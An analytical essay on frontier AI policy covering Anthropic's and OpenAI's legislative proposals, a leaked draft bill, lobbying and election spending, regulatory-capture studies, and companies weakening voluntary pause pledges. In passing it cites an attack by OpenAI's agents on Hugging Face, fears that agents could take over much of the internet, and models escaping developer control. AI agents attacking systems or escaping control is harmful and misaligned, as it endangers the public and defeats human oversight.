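Anthropic's attempt to persuade governments mostly failed. It had expected its models to cross clear thresholds, but the tests put them in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". A company unsure whether its model is dangerous can still add safeguards, but it has a weak case for asking everyone else to accept new duties. Anthropic also found that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It concluded that persuading governments would take long-term work and would not happen on its own as AI improved.

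The hoped-for government help had not come either. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. RAND judged that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

This assessment deserves some caution because Anthropic published it while dropping its pause pledge, which gave the company a reason to blame circumstances. Biological risk is nonetheless hard to measure. Multiple-choice questions about viruses test what a model knows, but not whether it would help an untrained person succeed in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. To find that out, researchers have to give one group the model and another only the internet, then watch both work for weeks.

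In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. An official could reasonably conclude from these results that AI gave no help or that it gave a moderate amount.

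A larger trial would be more conclusive, but it would need many more people. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and the true rate with AI is 10%, the model doubles the number of successful attackers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

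The other problem is that results can be out of date by the time they are published. The researchers ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. At the rate METR now reports, the length of task that models can complete would double more than twice in those eight months. Newer models also superseded those tested in the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, so even a clear result would have applied to a product that customers were ceasing to use.

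The information problem is therefore partly scientific. Even if a company shared everything it knew and a legislature had excellent staff, both might still be unable to say how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack. Better briefings would not fix this, but cheaper and faster experiments might. So might legislating on the basis of a plausible danger without waiting for proof.

Hacking ability is easier to measure than biological risk, which may explain why Mythos had more effect on Washington than years of biology tests. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, an engineer can run the attack to see whether it works, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a pandemic virus. The Mythos announcement came six weeks after Anthropic's pessimistic assessment, and within a month of the announcement the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting models.

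### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Anthropic's legislative proposals changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 it published a transparency framework that would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and made it illegal to lie about following their safety framework. Anthropic suggested covering only companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. The proposal would not have given the government power to stop a dangerous release.

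In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a set level of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He also thought President Trump's June order should have required testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

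Amodei gives two reasons for having asked for less at first. Few policymakers were willing to do more while they saw AI as another consumer app. And in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. Disclosure would give the public evidence that legislators could later use to write better-targeted rules.

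Amodei's evidence for the second point is Anthropic's experience with its own policy. When the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, unimportant items were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. Anthropic could amend its policy, but a statute is much harder to amend. He says this worry gave him mixed feelings about California's SB 1047.

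The 95% figure looks like an illustration, since he does not explain how to measure it, but the general claim is plausible. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. A statute that copied the first version would have locked in a testing schedule that the company soon found too rushed.

But the dangers were already known. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered biological weapons and models that act on their own, and the company added automated AI research in October 2024. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government experts. He compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, as he did again in 2026. The company asked for testing in 2023, settled for disclosure in 2025 and returned to testing once Mythos had made it politically possible, so its position did not simply grow stronger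 as the evidence came in.

An early law could have named the risks and left an agency to write and update the tests, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act works. Amodei's argument is good against detailed statutes but weaker against this kind of law, which might have given the government trained testers by the time Mythos arrived.

### The proposals compared

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and summarises it on a company page of the same title. Besides testing, developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall level of risk and engage at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook* adds that the reports would be due at least every six months, and that companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents. A system for rating and assigning evaluators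 would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

OpenAI had published a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, eight days earlier. It would write the main duties in California, New York and Illinois law into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". It would also make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release.

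OpenAI's plan differs most from Anthropic's framework in what happens after a bad result. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that evaluation should draw on many sources of expertise instead of relying on a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a government censor from standing between a company and its customers. But publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe, and the deadline rule would weaken the testing requirement most when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it misses the deadline, instead of automatically permitting the release.

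In September, Amodei raised his demands again in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They might need government help to reach this agreement because of competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

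Evaluators embedded in an AI company could tell officials how it trained a model and whether staff ignored a warning, which a tester who receives only the finished model cannot see. Bank supervisors in some countries work alongside bank employees in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs, and by late November Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work. He also noted that the voluntary White House accord of 29 September had recommended similar steps. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the accord's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

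The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and officials could stop training, internal use or public release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and would moderate the speed of progress across the industry.

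Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days, whereas Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company that waited three months alone could lose ground to rivals that did not, which is a fair argument for a law that binds them all. But because Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it proposes, officials cannot yet learn from its experience how the longer wait would work.

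| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who could stop a release | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency framework, July 2025 | The company | Nobody | States could adopt the framework themselves |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, once it has the capacity | Nobody | Federal law overrides them on frontier safety |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | A government agency or approved outsiders | The government | Federal law overrides them only if it is at least as strict |
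| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal court, at the department's request | Federal law overrides them on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A government agency or licensed outsiders | The government, which could also stop training and internal use | States stay free to go further in most areas |

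### The leaked bill

The draft bill in the table became public through a leak when Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after three people told the outlet that Anthropic had been pitching it to lawmakers (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026)). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

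Anthropic's bill would have required the Commerce Department to prove its case to a federal court before restricting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model first, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also have barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators could take payment from the lab if it did not depend on the result, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

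Safety campaigners were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. The bill contained no licensing or standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had promised in its June framework to prevent this kind of evaluator shopping.

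Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that some of Amodei's September ideas were too new to put into legal language. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. He compared the court procedure with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and argued that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. The June restrictions on Fable 5 make his concern about abuse easy to understand.

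Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered that the workplace comparison counts against the draft. Under the workplace safety law, a court can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing the employer's side. For AI, he would let the government stop the model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Cimino also said that the bill would not affect export controls and other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on any other agency suspending a model, and a judge might have had to decide which reading was right.

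Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut a model down. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages. Public criticism may have caused this change, or Anthropic may already have been moving that way. Either way, the critics could object only because someone leaked the text. Legislators may have received many other drafts, from companies and their opponents, that outsiders have been unable to compare with their authors' public statements.

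### Officials who depend on the companies

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Amodei partly concedes Karpf's objection in his November essay, where he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution because a single company that didn't cooperate could put the public at risk. They still disagree about how much of the resulting law a company like Anthropic should help design.

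Khan's more specific criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is about who defines the measures of severe risk. Officials would need such measures, including one for progress towards AI that improves itself, where no agreed measure exists. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the labs, using measurements the labs supply. Whoever defines the measures largely decides which models count as dangerous, so even a neutral statute could favour the industry if the industry had shaped the tests behind it.

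Some dependence is unavoidable, because most people who know how to test frontier models work at the labs or used to. Khan accepts this but wants CAISI, as safeguards, to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decisions on the text. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary government posts for industry experts, but no conflict-of-interest rules for those who may soon return to a lab. Khan also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors. Governments usually rely on such a market when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors could probably start sooner, and they would not depend on the labs for income.

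Disclosure needs a similar check. Under the blueprint, a lab would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would test whether the lab had followed its framework, but not whether the report left something out. Khan proposes giving a regulator the unredacted version and letting someone other than the lab settle disputes over redactions.

The blueprint is also much clearer about overriding state laws than about measuring risk. It names three state laws for Congress to build on and lists subjects to leave to the states, such as protecting young people. It does not define "severe risk", although the testing, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term. Definitions like this can take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and in June 2026 officials had still not decided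 which incidents counted.

If Congress overrode the state laws first, California's duties could disappear before their federal replacements worked. OpenAI partly addresses this by calling for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place" and for giving CAISI new responsibilities gradually. But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI can carry it out, and those could happen years apart. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has published its methods and begun testing.

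## Whether companies hasten or hold back legislation

Anthropic's draft bill became public only because someone leaked it. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, which subjects they lobbied on and which offices they contacted. But they don't have to report what they asked for, so readers can't tell from these reports whether a company wanted a stricter law or a weaker one.

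### Federal lobbying

Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and had spent just over $5.1 million by the end of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. PowerMap (2026) gives OpenAI's lobbying totals from 2023 to September 2025. The table's 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) for the first quarter and Quartz (2026) for the second.

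| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $210,000 | $260,000 |
| 2024 and 2025 | About $4.9 million | $1.76 million in 2024; $2.1 million in the first nine months of 2025 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

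The largest technology companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta spent $19.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $12.2 million, according to the political reform group Issue One (2025). Meta also led the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including many unrelated to frontier safety. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

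The two labs' lobbying budgets do little to explain why Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2023. The labs together spent less than half a million dollars that year, while senators were holding hearings and forums on AI. But larger companies spent far more, and a chief executive can visit a senator without paying a lobbyist. Companies also lobby harder when a bill looks likely to pass, so heavy lobbying in a year without a law would not prove that lobbying stopped one.

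### Election spending in 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs focused on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First formed months later to counter it and supports tighter regulation (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election records for The Intercept). Leading the Future's backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*).

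The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional race in New York. One candidate in that race was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story (Earle, 2026), reports that groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost in June. The money came too late to stop the RAISE Act, but legislators elsewhere may have concluded that sponsoring a similar bill could end their careers.

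Anthropic gave $40 million, in two gifts, to Public First Action, more than four times what the company had reported spending on federal lobbying through mid-2026. The Post calls the group a super PAC, while Sledge describes it as a nonprofit associated with Public First and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Even so, a large gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

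Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

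AI super PACs lost most of the races in which they supported Republicans, as well as their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Republicans lost in many places that year, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. The newsletter writer Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

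### Studies of industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a rule that serves the public interest has not captured them.

The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels of influence that experts named most often.

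| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately | 13 |
| Influence on academia | Companies fund research or control the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or publicise favourable ones | 9 |
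| Status | Officials defer to technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | Companies sponsor content and events or build ties with journalists | 7 |

One expert said that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's safety policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. California later built SB 53 around published safety frameworks, which fits this description. Wei and colleagues add that such influence is not always harmful. Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this made no sense because training a model might cost a billion dollars anyway. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

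These are informed impressions from a small, non-random sample. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. They also become outdated quickly. Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, two years before AI super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on an election.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public written comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

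Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave detailed legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

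Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence that companies capture regulators by controlling information. But their "business" category includes every kind of company that commented, not just frontier labs. They also measured what agencies received, not what they used, and a company with good access to officials may put little effort into a public comment. Tran and colleagues also cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about safety can steer officials towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Counting citations would not detect this kind of influence.

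Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article independently and agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences through discussion. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it can't show whether any of them delayed a law.

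### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, Perrigo (2023) published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

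Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. High-risk systems would face strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for those duties to fall on companies that use AI in risky ways instead of on those that build general-purpose models.

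OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work. It proposed relying instead on the act's separate requirement that companies label AI-generated content. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, and permission to make urgent safety updates without a lengthy official assessment.

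The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and instead gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Time, "They got what they asked for."

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it had described its approach to safety and commented on the draft of the EU's AI Act at the time. It said that the act had changed a great deal since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of ensuring that companies build and use AI safely. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had supported the act's separate category for powerful general-purpose models.

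The documents show that OpenAI privately sought lighter duties, but this does not clearly contradict Altman's testimony. He proposed licences for the most powerful systems, whereas the paper from eight months earlier was about whether every general-purpose system should count as high-risk. A company could consistently hold both views. However, OpenAI had told officials what it did not want without proposing a strict alternative. According to a Commission source, its staff did not say at the June meeting what good regulation should look like.

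The paper's influence is also hard to judge, since larger companies wanted the same thing. If it did help, it unexpectedly shortened the delay, because the duties in OpenAI's preferred category, though lighter, took effect 28 months before the postponed start of most high-risk rules.

### Two explanations for asking for regulation

Companies may ask for regulation because it serves their private interests. A complicated rule can shut out smaller rivals, a weak federal law can override stricter state ones, and a call for more study can delay new rules. Dickinson argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because legislators who know little about it turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies have their own interests to protect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which industries such as tobacco and fossil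 fuels disputed the evidence of harm to delay regulation.

The more charitable explanation is that labs want to be more careful but cannot afford to slow down alone. Suppose two labs could each wait three months before releasing a model. Each lab that waits loses 5 in business but improves safety for everyone, which is worth 3 to each lab. A lab that waits alone loses 2 overall, while its rival gains 3. If both wait, each gains 1. Both labs should therefore support a law that requires them to wait, even though neither will do so voluntarily.

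Now suppose the labs place no value on safety, but the same law would bankrupt a smaller competitor and bring each lab new customers worth 6. After paying the cost of 5, each lab is again 1 better off. The labs would support the law just as strongly and could give the same speeches about it.

Exempting the smaller competitor from the law would distinguish the two cases. Labs that wanted the safety would still gain 1 each, but labs that wanted the customers would lose 5 and should turn against the law. A company that mainly wants to override state laws should lose interest in a federal bill that leaves them in place. A company that wants time should prefer distant or vague duties to a strict bill that is about to pass. In each case, the company's private requests are the best evidence, but they are usually the hardest to obtain.

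American frontier laws already exempt smaller developers from their main duties, which weakens the theory that labs support these laws to shut out small rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, although it opposes a central AI regulator. Large labs could still use a law against each other. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

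### The record of each company

Anthropic has the strongest claim to want rules that bind everyone. It endorsed SB 53, which spares smaller developers, and has since proposed letting the government block its releases. It also accepted embedded evaluators and paused general releases before any law required either. A company interested only in hindering competitors would have little reason to take on those burdens first.

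SB 53 was an easy test, though, because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. The leaked draft of October 2026 counts against the company, since it would have overridden state laws and required the government to go to court before stopping a model. Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic uses safety to shut out its rivals, and James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". A better test would be a strict bill, close to passing, that imposed large new costs on Anthropic and left state laws alone, but Congress has not yet produced one.

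**OpenAI** fits the self-interested explanation better, particularly on state laws. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should act, and its 2026 blueprint would override state rules without giving the federal testing centre the power to block a release. Its president also helped fund the network that campaigned against Bores, although his donations are not company policy. However, OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice and backed Amodei's September call to slow development.

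The veto of SB 1047 is the best case for estimating how much opposition like OpenAI's delayed legislation. However, the governor's published reasons had little to do with OpenAI's main argument. The companies may have influenced him in other ways, but his veto message does not show it.

xAI is harder to classify. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to his own company, and xAI also backed the September proposal. This support could reflect real concern about safety, or it could reflect competitive interest, since xAI was little more than a year old when Musk endorsed the bill and a newcomer can gain from a rule that slows the leaders. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European Code, which fits either explanation.

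Google and Microsoft have accepted some rules while trying to limit their own duties. Both lobbied to lighten the AI Act's demands on developers of general-purpose models. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against these companies, lists both among those seeking a federal ban on state AI laws, along with Meta and OpenAI. Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the European Code. Neither company has supported strict rules as prominently as Anthropic has, so their conduct is less at odds with their public statements.

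**Meta** has mostly resisted binding rules openly. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European Code, and its chief executive spoke to President Trump shortly before the White House cancelled the May order. Meta's main objection to SB 1047 was about the bill's effect on downloadable models, which was also a real problem for people outside the company. Meta has the largest lobbying budget of the companies compared here, but the disclosures don't show how much of it the company spent on frontier safety.

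## What happens to voluntary safety rules while law is pending

Labs have rewritten their own safety rules while lobbying over the laws that might replace them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House and said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. If companies keep such promises, the delay before a law takes effect matters less.

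### Audits of past promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models in tests. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

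The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. Some signatories do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on how the commitments were designed, with vague wording and nobody assigned to check compliance. They recommend precise promises tailored to what each company does, followed by a public report after, for example,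 six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more recent and covers nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Published a framework? |
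|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The clearest broken promises are in the last column. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) were among the companies that promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the institute found that neither had one.

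The grades are partly a matter of opinion. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition and xAI's fell from D, but the institute had since added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes in grade mean little.

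The reviewers' comments on the companies' written promises are better evidence of change over time. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

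### How the texts changed

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

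Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the pledge. The table shows the main changes that Williams and Freund identify.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if the required safeguards were not ready | No such promise |
| Stopping hostile states from stealing weights | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
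| Planning ahead | Safeguards set for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set for the next level only |
| AI that automates research | A written case that the risk is acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No promise of such a case, and a higher threshold |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Matching competitors | No general promise | Adopt a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |
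| Public reporting | System cards | System cards, regular Risk Reports and a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept its existing protections. Version 3.0 of its safety policy also dropped, without explanation, the references to cyber operations, a danger the company had been assessing without making it a formal category. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system.

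OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected that the company's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

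OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge in version 3.0, so that version cannot have prompted the clause. But OpenAI added it six months after Anthropic widened its own exception. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated.

### Can one company hold back alone?

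Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also hoped that governments would act on its test results, and they mostly had not. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause.

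The index's reviewers answer that rules which depend on competitors encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose five labs each promise to keep their safeguards unless a rival drops its own. If one lab drops them, the other four are free to follow. Each lab also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so a convenient mistake could also free it to drop its own. If one of the five made an unconditional promise and kept it, its models would still have safeguards, though it might lose customers.

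Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become more interested in those practices. This is his own account, but voluntary measures could plausibly spread this way without a law. He adds in a footnote that the method also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that a lab that could influence others from second place would lose less by slowing down. Mowshowitz also thinks the safety standard at the "top" of this race is far too low.

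Williams and Freund, writing in their own names for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first disliked version 3.0 but later came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to admit limits than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

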